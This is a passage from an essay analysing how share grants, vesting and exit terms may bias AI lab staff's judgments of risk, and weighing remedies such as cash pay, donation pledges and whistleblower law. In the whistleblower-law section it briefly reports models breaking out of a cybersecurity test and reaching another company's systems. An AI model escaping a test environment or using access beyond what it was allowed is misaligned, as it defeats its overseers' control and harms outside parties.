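He accepted the shares anyway, because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, but he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He planned to give the shares up later if his role or the wider situation changed. He noted that he would have a conflict of interest even before any shares vested, because he stood to receive them by staying.

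Carlsmith is unusually open about wanting the money, and counting it as a reason makes him less likely to fool himself about why he took the shares. The weak point is his plan to reconsider later, because by then he will have more shares to lose and many of the people he consults will be colleagues who own shares too. He could have decided beforehand which changes would make him give up his shares, such as gaining a say over whether a model is released.

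### Would pledging the shares to charity help?

Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's pretraining team, replied in the same discussion that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. He had also thought about irrevocably pledging all of them, mainly because it could be useful for outsiders to see that one employee was free of this bias. He doubted it would change his own behaviour much.

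His main argument was that shares pledged to charity still give their owner a reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially, but that they would add little to the reason he already had. Other employees have far more money to give than he does, and they favour much the same causes. He estimated that his altruistic incentive for the company to do well was already 99% as strong without the shares.

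The argument can be checked with invented figures. An employee owns $10 million in shares and has pledged half, and his colleagues have pledged $5 billion to causes he supports. The $5 billion is not an extravagant assumption, because it is only about 2% of what Anthropic's outstanding options and stock units were worth at the listing price ($230 billion). He is deciding whether to press for a delay that would cut the share price by 10%. The table leaves out the company's matching donations.

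| What a 10% fall costs | If he keeps the shares and the pledge | If he gives up all his shares |
|---|---|---|
| His own wealth | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Good causes, through his pledge | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Good causes, through colleagues' pledges | $500 million | $500 million |

Thomas is right about the charitable money, because giving up the shares would reduce the loss to good causes by only 0.1%. But it would remove all of the employee's personal loss, so the argument doesn't apply to the half he keeps. Thomas expects to give most of that half away too, so the argument is stronger for him than for a colleague who plans to buy a house with it. It also depends on his colleagues giving the money away, and to causes he cares about.

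The argument also raises a new worry, because it implies that the employee has a $500 million charitable stake in a high share price. People watch themselves for greed, but they are less likely to be suspicious of wanting good causes to have more money. Thomas could answer, as he partly did, that Anthropic's effect on the world matters far more to an altruist than what its staff can donate. That is a good answer for someone who has already judged that effect correctly, but the money can bias that judgment.

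Charitable intentions may increase employees' financial stake in Anthropic. Thomas believed that many people who had been able to sell shares used the proceeds to exercise more of their options, partly because this would greatly increase what they could donate if the price rose. Anyone who did this put money back into the company that they could have kept or donated immediately.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, had used similar reasoning when Scholl questioned him about his wife's shares. She is the president of Anthropic, and he said that giving up the shares would hardly change his conflict of interest, since he would still be married to her. But he drew a more cautious conclusion than Thomas did. He called the conflict significant and permanent, which is a reason to limit what someone decides, and pointed out that his new job gave him no authority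 over grants.

Thomas also said that when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, he never noticed himself thinking about his shares. If money were driving his decisions, he said, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. This is supported by Moore and colleagues' experiment, where the agents detected only about 3% of the bias in their own valuations.

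His remark about tax is better evidence, because it concerns his behavior and not only his feelings. But someone who can't be bothered with tax planning may still find it unpleasant to conclude that his employer, and with it his fortune, should shrink. In a separate comment, Thomas himself warned that Anthropic's leaders might report things in self-serving ways that don't feel like deception to them, and the same could be true of him.

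He conceded much of this, saying he was biased "in a ton of ways" by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. He thought that his shares added only a tiny fraction to these biases, and that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on AI perhaps ten times as much. He added that readers were entitled not to believe him.

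Thomas may well be right that friends matter more than shares, as Moore and colleagues suspected. But it is less embarrassing to admit to being swayed by friends than by money, so people may rank friends first even if money influences them more. One commenter accepted Thomas's ranking and concluded that employees should refuse shares and also plan how to deal with their friends' influence.

Other commenters focused more on whether people would believe Carlsmith. One suggested that a shareholder who calls for caution is more persuasive to colleagues, because he could lose money too. The same person thought this wouldn't work with the public, who often assume that talk of extinction is good for business. Thomas agreed that credibility gave Carlsmith a stronger reason to refuse shares than he himself had, but doubted that refusing would improve Carlsmith's thinking.

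### Attachment to the work

Yoshua Bengio's research on deep learning helped make today's AI models possible. Bengio (2026) wrote in an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He says he could no longer keep reasoning this way after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and he has since devoted himself to reducing the risks.

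He blames love of the work and doesn't mention money. If he is right, a researcher could give up every share and still be biased. But ChatGPT was also new evidence about how fast the technology was moving, so an unbiased person would have become more worried too. He also says he had heard the arguments earlier and brushed them aside, which is stronger evidence of bias.

Bengio asks staff to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the race, and says that those who truly put safety first should leave. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information that outsiders lack. His own story suggests that honest reflection may not be enough, since years of it left him comfortable until an outside event upset his view. He also has an interest in what they decide, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and the letter says LawZero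 needs people like its readers.

Jacob Coxon has described colleagues who accepted that the race would happen and got on with their work, even though they thought it might well end in disaster. They may be underrating the value of taking no part in it, because they assume that nothing they do will make a difference.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, came close to describing a similar experience when he resigned in February 2026. In a passage of his letter quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he says he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, and had "seen this within myself". He wanted to set aside "the structures that have held me", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, which includes a joke about whether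 his shares had just vested. The letter is evidence that he felt a pull, but he doesn't say in it whether the structures were money, colleagues, the work or something else.

### What people noticed after they left

On 5 October 2026 New York Magazine ran interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) describes the interviews in Chinese. The eight left for different reasons, including fear of losing control of the technology, objections to military work, and a belief that they could study AI's effect on jobs better from outside.

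Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. By his account, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so had reason to play down the worst risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to see its competitors as villains, which meant it had to stay ahead of them. Staff at both companies ended up with a reason to keep building. Since opposite views led to the same convenient conclusion, it is fair to suspect that people settled on the conclusion before the arguments for it. But both arguments could be sound, and Wu was describing two employers he had chosen to leave.

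Coxon's recollections are more about what he paid attention to than about money. At first his job felt much like any other mathematical research, and the larger questions seemed like someone else's business. He also said that staying at a lab is a way of coping with powerlessness, because people who watch the next model being trained feel a little safer. He said Anthropic's staff call themselves ants and readily move to duller, less prestigious work when the mission needs it. People who do this are not simply after money or status, but having given up status for the mission gives them one more reason to keep believing in it.

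After Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, one researcher told him that he was now nobody and had no one to protect him. Huxiu reports that in the interviews, leaving a lab is compared to giving up citizenship. It also reports that New York Magazine confirmed Kokotajlo kept his vested shares. A researcher who fears losing her standing more than her shares would stay even if the company paid everyone in cash instead of stock.

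David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and handled the safety reports for twelve model releases, described a simpler obstacle in The Atlantic that month. He and his colleagues were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had little time to consider whether anything fundamental should change. This explanation doesn't depend on any motive. It is also one of the more believable explanations people give for their past behavior, because a former employer could check how busy the team was.

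Shaya Zarkesh wrote, after leaving Anthropic, that he saw his own motivated reasoning only once he was out. One would expect him to say this if he had been biased, but a person might also sincerely say it after changing his mind for some other reason. Leaving changes a person's income, daily company and sense of purpose at about the same time, so even someone who is right about having been biased can't easily tell which of these caused the bias.

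### People who say money doesn't sway them

In September 2026 an unnamed employee told CNN that they would give up all their shares for a 1% better chance of survival, but nobody is offering them that trade. Suppose the employee has $10 million in shares, means one percentage point, and values smaller improvements in proportion. An improvement of a thousandth of a point would then be worth $10,000 to them. Few people think that their resignation would improve humanity's chances by more than that, and resigning might cost them millions. So the employee could be sincere and still stay for the money.

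The statement also concerns only what the employee values, and a stake can bias even a highly principled person's estimate of the danger.

When a Stanford professor asked Coxon in November 2026 why he hadn't given up his OpenAI shares, he said he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he wasn't sure that leaving had been right and might go back to a lab. He evidently thinks the company reckless while holding its shares, which is a counterexample to the claim that a stake always corrupts judgment. But he can't show what he would have thought without the shares, and he had already made his accusations in public before that exchange.

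Some people with much to lose have voiced doubts without leaving. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon's resignation that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He said he wasn't sure. He presumably owns a lot of shares. If so, they didn't stop him from having or voicing the doubt, though they may have delayed it.

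Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems less sure that money has no effect. Fore writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money ahead of the mission, and that the company has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question can't reveal much, because every candidate knows which answer the interviewer wants, but it does get people to imagine the loss before they have any shares, which is the best time to do it.

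### How much weight these accounts can bear

Current employees' denials that money has affected their judgment are weak evidence, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 90% of unbiased employees would deny it, and 80% of biased ones would too, because most of them can't tell. If an outsider starts out thinking an employee is equally likely to be biased or unbiased, her denial should raise the outsider's estimate that she is unbiased only from 50% to 53%. On the same invented figures, an employee who says that money *has* affected her judgment is 67% likely to be biased.

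Admissions of possible bias from people still in the job are stronger evidence because they are awkward to make. Carlsmith and Thomas both own or expect to own shares, and both concede that their surroundings could be distorting their views. They gain little by saying so except a reputation for candour, though that reputation matters in their circle. It is also easier to admit bias in general than to name a particular judgment it might have spoiled. Thomas named the sources of his bias but no mistaken conclusion, and Carlsmith discussed risks he had not yet faced.

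Former staff find it much easier than current staff to admit that they were biased. A researcher who now thinks her old employer reckless has to explain why she worked there for three years, and "I was deceiving myself" is a kinder explanation than "I knew and stayed for the money". It also discredits the colleagues who stayed, because she can say they are deceiving themselves too. If half of the biased leavers say they were biased, and so do 40% of the unbiased ones, an outsider who thought there was a 50% chance that a leaver had been biased should raise that estimate only to 56% after hearing the confession.

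Memory makes this worse, because someone who now puts the risk at 60% may not remember how the evidence looked when she put it at 20%, and so may overestimate how obvious the truth was. Notes or messages from the time would be better evidence than a later interview. For example, they might show that a researcher dismissed an incident at her own company but condemned the same thing at a rival.

Like the stories of people who resigned, these accounts are more reliable about pressure than about bias. The best evidence they offer on bias is agreement between people with opposite interests. Thomas, who stayed, and Coxon, who left, both describe a workplace whose shared outlook is hard to resist. Neither describes money as the main influence, but both may have reasons not to.

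A good survey could give better evidence than any of the published reports. The New York Times article on the September group chats came closest, drawing on a dozen employees at several companies. Six of them said some staff were urging top executives to pause development, according to the version in The Straits Times, *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. People who agree to speak to a reporter are unlikely to be typical, and the article doesn't report what they said about their own pay.

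An anonymous survey of everyone at a company could ask how likely they think it is to cut corners on safety, how many unvested shares they have, and whether they have ever kept quiet about a concern for fear of losing their job. It could also describe the same incident to all staff, telling half that it happened at their own company and half that it happened at a rival. If people judged the rival more harshly, and the gap was wider among those with more shares, that would be evidence of bias that didn't depend on anyone noticing or admitting it. To separate the effect of money from belief in the mission, the survey would need to compare people who joined at about the same time.

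## Proposals for reducing the pressures

If such a survey showed that shares were swaying a company's staff, the company could change how it pays them. Charities and legislators can reduce what researchers lose by leaving or speaking out, and researchers can take some precautions themselves. Tom's case gives a rough idea of how much each proposal would achieve. At the end of his first year, resigning would cost him $7.5 million in unvested shares and $600,000 in salary. He values taking no part in the harm at $15 million, so he should leave only if he thinks the chance of harm is above 54%.

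### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Nearly everyone at a frontier AI company receives much of their pay in shares, including the staff who judge whether a new model is safe to release. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this an extreme conflict of interest and proposes that companies pay safety evaluators in cash.

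The effect on Tom depends on when he gets the cash. If the company had paid him $125,000 a quarter in cash since he joined, instead of shares, resigning now would lose him $1.5 million of that pay and $600,000 in other salary. His break-even point would be 14%. If the company instead turned his unvested shares into $7.5 million in cash, paid on the old vesting dates, leaving would lose him as much as it would now. But a fall in the share price would no longer hurt him, so he would have less reason to think well of the company. Both arrangements would reduce his bias, but only the first would also reduce the pressure on him to stay. Neither would make him impartial, since the agents in Moore and colleagues' study were biased even on a flat fee.

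One commenter on the post, who supports the idea, also gave the best argument against it. When an evaluator with a lot of shares calls for a halt, colleagues can see that it will cost her money, so they are more likely to believe her. They are also more likely to listen if they think of her as one of their own, and special pay could mark her out as a representative of the AI safety community. Another commenter replied that a company should act on an evaluator's estimate under rules it fixed in advance, and that if her loyalty or sacrifice affects the outcome, the rules have failed. The first commenter agreed but doubted that companies would have such rules in practice.

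So the choice between shares and cash depends partly on whether evaluators' warnings are mostly ignored or never made. Shares can add weight to a warning only if the evaluator gives one, and they may stop her from seeing the need for it. Cash might also attract somewhat pessimistic evaluators, who may be what a company needs. In Hales and colleagues' experiment, the more optimistic participants preferred pay linked to a share price.

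The company could probably afford to pay its evaluators entirely in cash. One commenter estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. On those figures, paying 100 evaluators entirely in cash would require about $57 million more cash a year. Nusca reported that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on share-based pay in 2025. The evaluators might be harder to persuade. Tom would have received $2 million in cash over four years, while his shares are worth $10 million, so the company might have to offer much more than the grant's original value.

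It would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Executives usually make the final decision on a release and tend to own the most shares. One commenter would prefer that no technical or policy staff had a stake in profits, but thought this might be too expensive. The commenter also suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI improved the world enormously and safely. Someone would have to judge whether that had happened, and the holders would still gain if somebody built the technology.

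Another commenter suggested that companies pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. The reply was that this would exclude competent people without other income, and that people who work for nothing are often rewarded elsewhere. A successful warning is also hard to prove right, because it prevents the disaster.

No frontier AI company appears to have adopted cash pay for evaluators. A commenter noted that job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered shares to safety staff. A year later, Joe Carlsmith accepted shares for his work on Claude's character.

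### Ending the vesting cliff

Companies have already removed some vesting cliffs, for their own reasons. OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the change should encourage risk-taking, Bloomberg reported. She presumably meant bold research, but a new employee who isn't afraid of losing her first shares is also freer to object to a release.

Suppose Tom had wanted to resign after nine months, when the share price had already risen fivefold. With a twelve-month cliff, he would have lost the $1.875 million in shares he had earned by then. Removing the cliff would have let him keep them, but would make no difference once he had been there for a year.

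Removing the cliff mainly helps new recruits, who may be unusually well placed to judge the company. They can compare it with their last employer, and they haven't had long to make friends there or absorb its assumptions. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic two months before his cliff.

Employers risk paying a lot to people who leave almost at once. OpenAI evidently accepted that risk, but Carta thinks OpenAI's decision is unlikely to change how start-ups in general grant shares. Companies could also reverse a change made to win recruits when they no longer have to compete so hard for them.

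A company could go further and shorten the whole vesting schedule. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced in 2021 that it would replace four-year grants with annual ones. If Tom's company gave him $500,000 in shares each year, at that year's share price and vesting within the year, he could leave at the end of his first year without losing any promised shares. He would still give up three future grants and $600,000 in salary, a total of $2.1 million, the same as with cash. But unlike an evaluator paid in cash, he would own shares in the company he was evaluating until he could sell them.

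### Exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, staff who refused to promise silence risked losing shares they had already earned. Tom would have risked his $2.5 million in vested shares as well. Resigning and keeping his freedom to speak would have cost him $10.6 million, and his break-even point would have been 71%. OpenAI withdrew the threat in May 2024, which brought the cost of resigning publicly close to that of resigning quietly.

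Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe how the controversy led to an open letter a few weeks later. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In their view, the confidentiality terms they had signed kept them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because it protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies to:

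- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested pay to punish such criticism
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff voice concerns about risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

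Companies have the most reason to resist the last request. A researcher who publishes details of a model's weaknesses might help criminals exploit them, and she alone would decide that the other channels had failed. The signatories could answer that a company with a good internal channel would rarely face this problem, but a researcher whose complaint the company has rejected may mistakenly conclude that the channel is broken.

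OpenAI has largely met the first request by removing the ban on criticism from its standard exit paperwork. California has since made a version of the second request law for large developers, though the law requires only an internal channel.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the law should punish companies merely for imposing silencing agreements. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already has such a rule, Rule 21F-17, for reports of possible securities law violations. The agency can fine a company for using an agreement that impedes those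 reports even if the agreement never silenced anyone. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues concede that companies keep writing such agreements, so the fines may be too small.

### Giving the shares away

Binding pledges to donate shares are the only proposal that frontier AI companies have encouraged with money. Anthropic matched early employees' pledges three to one, but its careers page offers newer recruits a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of a share grant, according to The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) put at about $3.7 billion each in January 2026, but that pledge is reportedly not legally binding.

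OpenAI also lets current and former staff donate eligible shares. A source told The Verge that the company had promised this to attract recruits, but was about eighteen months late in allowing it and gave staff little time to donate.

A pledge to donate shares lowers an employee's own cost of leaving, because he would have given away some of the shares he forfeits. But if the company matches the pledge, the cost can rise for an employee who also cares about the charities' losses. Suppose Tom has pledged a quarter of his grant and the company will match it. If he resigns, he loses $5.6 million in shares he would have kept. The charities lose $1.9 million from him and another $1.9 million from the company, because he can't donate shares that never vest. If he counts only his own losses, his cost of leaving falls from $8.1 million to $6.2 million, and his break-even point falls to about 42%.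 If he cares about the charities' money as much as his own, his cost rises to $10 million and his break-even point to 67%.

Under the older three-to-one match on half of his shares, his cost of leaving would be more than $19 million by that second measure. If he still valued avoiding the harm at $15 million, even certainty that the company was doing harm would not justify quitting. An altruist would probably put a higher value on avoiding it, but a generous match can still give an employee who wants to do good a strong reason to stay.

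Pledges also don't set a date for the charity to sell the shares. A donor who puts off the decision for years keeps an interest in the share price, and rich donors often give more slowly than they promised. A pledge would do more to reduce this interest if the shares went to the charity as soon as they vested and the charity sold them at the first opportunity. But Drake Thomas's reasoning suggests that an employee would still think about his colleagues' donations.

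### Paying people who leave or speak

Outside organisations can help with the costs that companies don't want to reduce. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded by Karl Koch, one of Sayidali's co-authors, supports insiders who raise concerns. AIWI lists funds that give AI insiders free legal advice and grants towards their legal costs. Each fund decides case by case, so an employee can't be sure of support before she speaks out, although she may apply to several. One of the funds, run by a group called LASST, may no longer be operating. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it as inactive.

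Legal help matters most to people who fear the company will sue them or who want to fight a dismissal. It does little for Tom if he wants to resign quietly. Charitable funders also give grants to people moving into AI safety work. A grant that covered Tom's $200,000-a-year pay cut would lower his cost of leaving to $7.5 million, but his break-even point would fall only to 50%.

Replacing his shares as well would cost $7.5 million. Doing this for twenty people like him would cost $150 million, enough to pay a hundred safety researchers $500,000 a year for three years. A funder would probably rather pay the researchers. Smaller sums could do more good for a junior employee with few shares, or for someone whose savings are all in shares she can't yet sell. She may need only a loan.

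A charitable funder that wants to slow AI development benefits from dramatic resignations, so it may favour applicants with dramatic stories. If it paid only people who criticised their former employer, it would give them a financial reason to do so, and companies could dismiss their warnings as paid advocacy. That would be harder to do with Coxon, who gave up money to speak. A fund could reduce the problem by paying a fixed sum to anyone who left a safety job, whatever they said afterwards, but much of the money would go to people who were leaving anyway.

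Some of the money may come from the companies' own staff. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge, charities concerned with AI safety could receive billions of dollars, with the amount depending on Anthropic's share price. A charity that relied on such gifts might hesitate to support Anthropic's critics.

### Whistleblower law

The main American proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report certain dangers to a manager with authority to act, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. A company that punished them might have to reinstate them and pay damages and twice their lost wages. Employees could not sign these rights away, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*,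 published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

Unlike most existing law, the bill does not require the employee to allege a crime. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI models that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and told the government, it is unclear whether any current federal law would have protected her, because she would have been reporting a danger rather than an offence. The bill covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, health or national security, a standard that federal law has long applied to government employees.

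Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but list its weaknesses. One is that it protects a report of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. An employer that is already fixing a problem may not deserve an official complaint, but that only justifies the regulator closing the case quickly, not the company punishing the employee.

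The bill also leaves unclear whether back pay includes lost shares. Suppose Tom earns a salary of $500,000, his company fires him after a year for reporting a danger, and he wins his case two years later, having earned nothing since. He has lost $1 million in salary and $5 million in shares. Double back pay would give him $2 million if the court counted only salary and $12 million if it also counted shares. Gitau and colleagues think the current wording probably allows courts to count shares, but note that judges often treat such losses as speculative and that a California court recently held that stock options are not wages. They propose that the bill mention shares explicitly.

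They also suggest that dismissal within 90 days of a report should count as retaliation unless the company can prove otherwise, as it already does in California. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but under this rule OpenAI would have had to prove its case. However, an employee who expected to be fired for poor work could protect herself by filing a report first.

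Other suggestions would extend protection to outside researchers who test models without pay, fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and allow people to go public when official channels fail or the danger is imminent. The bill does not mention public statements, so it would not clearly protect someone who, like Coxon, posted her accusations on X while still employed. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 goes further. It covers reports of danger to health and safety, can protect disclosures to the press in serious cases, and cancels any agreement that would prevent a protected report. The Act is relevant to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

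California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already protects AI employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover Tom. It protects reports of danger only when the risk is catastrophic, meaning it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's own rules, such as the duty to publish a safety framework. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better because it covers more people and more kinds of report while still protecting companies' legitimate trade secrets.

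Companies might respond to either law by telling fewer employees about safety problems, which would leave fewer people able to spot a mistake. The risk is smaller when staff can report only to managers and officials, who can keep the information secret, than when they can go to the press. This is a reason to set strict conditions for public disclosure.

The federal bill had not passed by 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

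If neither passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That won't necessarily hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, and many Democrats have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, combined whistleblower protections with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Its sponsors have since split it into separate bills. The office of one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has said the package would move California's frontier safety rules to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If that also displaced the whistleblower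 protections in California's SB 53, staff could lose rights they already have unless Congress replaced them in full.

These laws protect people whom a company punishes for reporting, so they would make it safer for Tom to stay and speak up, but resigning would still cost him $8.1 million. A researcher who trusted the protection might therefore report her concerns from inside instead of quitting.

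### Rewards for reporting

American financial regulators go further and pay for useful information. The SEC gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Sayidali and colleagues note that outsiders can claim too. The Legal 500 points out that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward.

For a reward to replace Tom's $7.5 million in shares, the penalty would have to be between $25 million and $75 million. Companies could be fined for rushing safety tests only if a law prohibited it, but some AI misconduct is already illegal under other laws. The SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI, and a company that lied to investors about its safety testing might also be committing fraud. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, its staff may have more chances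 to report false statements to investors.

Gitau and colleagues suggest another kind of payment, in which whistleblowers who win retaliation cases would receive their unvested shares early. Tom's shares could be worth millions, but they would lose value if his warning lowered the company's share price, so a fixed cash payment would be better.

Dyck and colleagues found little evidence in health care fraud cases that rewards attract baseless accusations, but auditors can check a false invoice much more easily than a claim that a model is dangerous. A reward set as a percentage of the penalty can also tempt someone to wait while the offence, and so the likely penalty, grows. With AI, that could mean waiting until after the model's release.

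### Protecting visa holders

A dismissed visa holder may have to leave the country long before a court decides whether the company retaliated. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or declining to renew a visa petition because of a protected report should count as retaliation. The government would also have to let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable until the case ended. She would need to show documents that made her claim credible, but she would not have to win the case first.

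They describe the POWER Act as direct precedent for this arrangement, but it is only a proposed law, so it is evidence that legislators have drafted the idea before but not that the idea works. Critics could object that a worker about to lose her job for ordinary reasons would have a strong motive to file a complaint. Requiring documents would stop some of these claims, though a worker who planned ahead could create the documents. The arrangement is unlikely to be adopted soon because the administration has proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period.

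The measure would also do nothing for someone who resigns. Tom would still need his next employer to file before he gave notice. A fund could make that easier, without any change in the law, by paying an immigration lawyer to work for small charities. The fund could also help researchers with strong publication records petition for their own green cards.

### When leaving becomes easier

The main proposals would change Tom's position as follows, leaving out the visa risk:

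| Terms | What he gives up by resigning | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Present terms | $8.1 million | 54% |
| Cash salary from the start instead of shares | $2.1 million | 14% |
| Unvested shares turned into cash, due on the same dates | $8.1 million | 54% |
| A quarter of his grant pledged and matched, counting the charities' loss as his own | $10 million | 67% |
| An outside grant covering his pay cut | $7.5 million | 50% |
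| Federal whistleblower law | $8.1 million | 54% |

Reducing what researchers lose by quitting doesn't always benefit the public. An evaluator who loses little by leaving may quit after the first serious disagreement, when she could have won the argument by staying. Being paid in cash instead of shares may also make her less committed to the company, because she no longer benefits from its success. If ten of the twenty people on a safety team have grave doubts and all ten leave, the remaining team consists of the ten who were least worried. In 2024, OpenAI lost much of its staff working on long-term risks, including some of its most persistent internal critics.

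The main reply, also from Hirschman's work, is that managers listen more carefully to people who could easily leave. A company has more reason to take its evaluators' objections seriously if it knows they would each lose only $2 million by resigning, rather than $8 million. This works if the evaluators are hard to replace and their departure would embarrass the company. Managers who regard the safety team as an obstacle may welcome the resignations.

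Protecting whistleblowers and ending silencing agreements carry less of this risk, because they make it safer to object without making it cheaper to quit. Cash pay would be easier to defend if the company also promised to publish how many people leave its safety team, so that outsiders would at least learn of a sudden exodus.

### What a researcher can do alone

A researcher doesn't have to wait for any of this. She can judge the evidence before she works out what she stands to lose, as the experiments on commissions suggest. Suppose Tom first calculates that his break-even point is 54%. When he then estimates the chance of harm, he knows that any answer below 54% lets him keep $8.1 million. If he writes down his estimate first, he can't adjust it to fit.

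Tom already knows that he is rich on paper, so the precaution can only partly protect him. Even when advisers in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiment assessed the products before learning which one paid them, most still recommended that one. But whenever something worrying happens, Tom can make a habit of writing down that day what happened, what he thinks it means and how likely he thinks serious harm is, before anyone discusses what it might do to the share price. If he later wants to lower the figure, he will have to say which new fact justifies the change. He should keep confidential details out of his notes or store them where company rules allow.

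An employee who isn't sure whether what he has seen is a cause for concern can also consult independent experts through Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI. He asks a question anonymously, without revealing confidential information, and he and AIWI together choose the experts, who answer over a secure platform. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom help to run or advise such work, present the service as a way to get technical advice before deciding whether to report anything.

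A question stripped of confidential details may leave out the fact that matters most. Experts who agree to answer such questions may also worry about AI more than most of their colleagues do, and AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection. Tom can allow for this by asking for at least one expert known to be sceptical of catastrophic risks. He should also ask each expert how likely the harm is rather than whether to resign, because that decision depends on his family, his finances and how much he thinks he can achieve by staying, which the experts can't judge.

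A friend at a rival company could also help. Her shares might gain value if Tom's employer got into trouble, so her bias would tend to be the opposite of his. Each could read the public record of an incident at the other's company and write down an estimate before they compared notes. If Tom put the chance of serious harm from his employer at 30% and she put it at 60%, neither figure would be reliable, but he would have a good reason to find out which facts they disagreed about.
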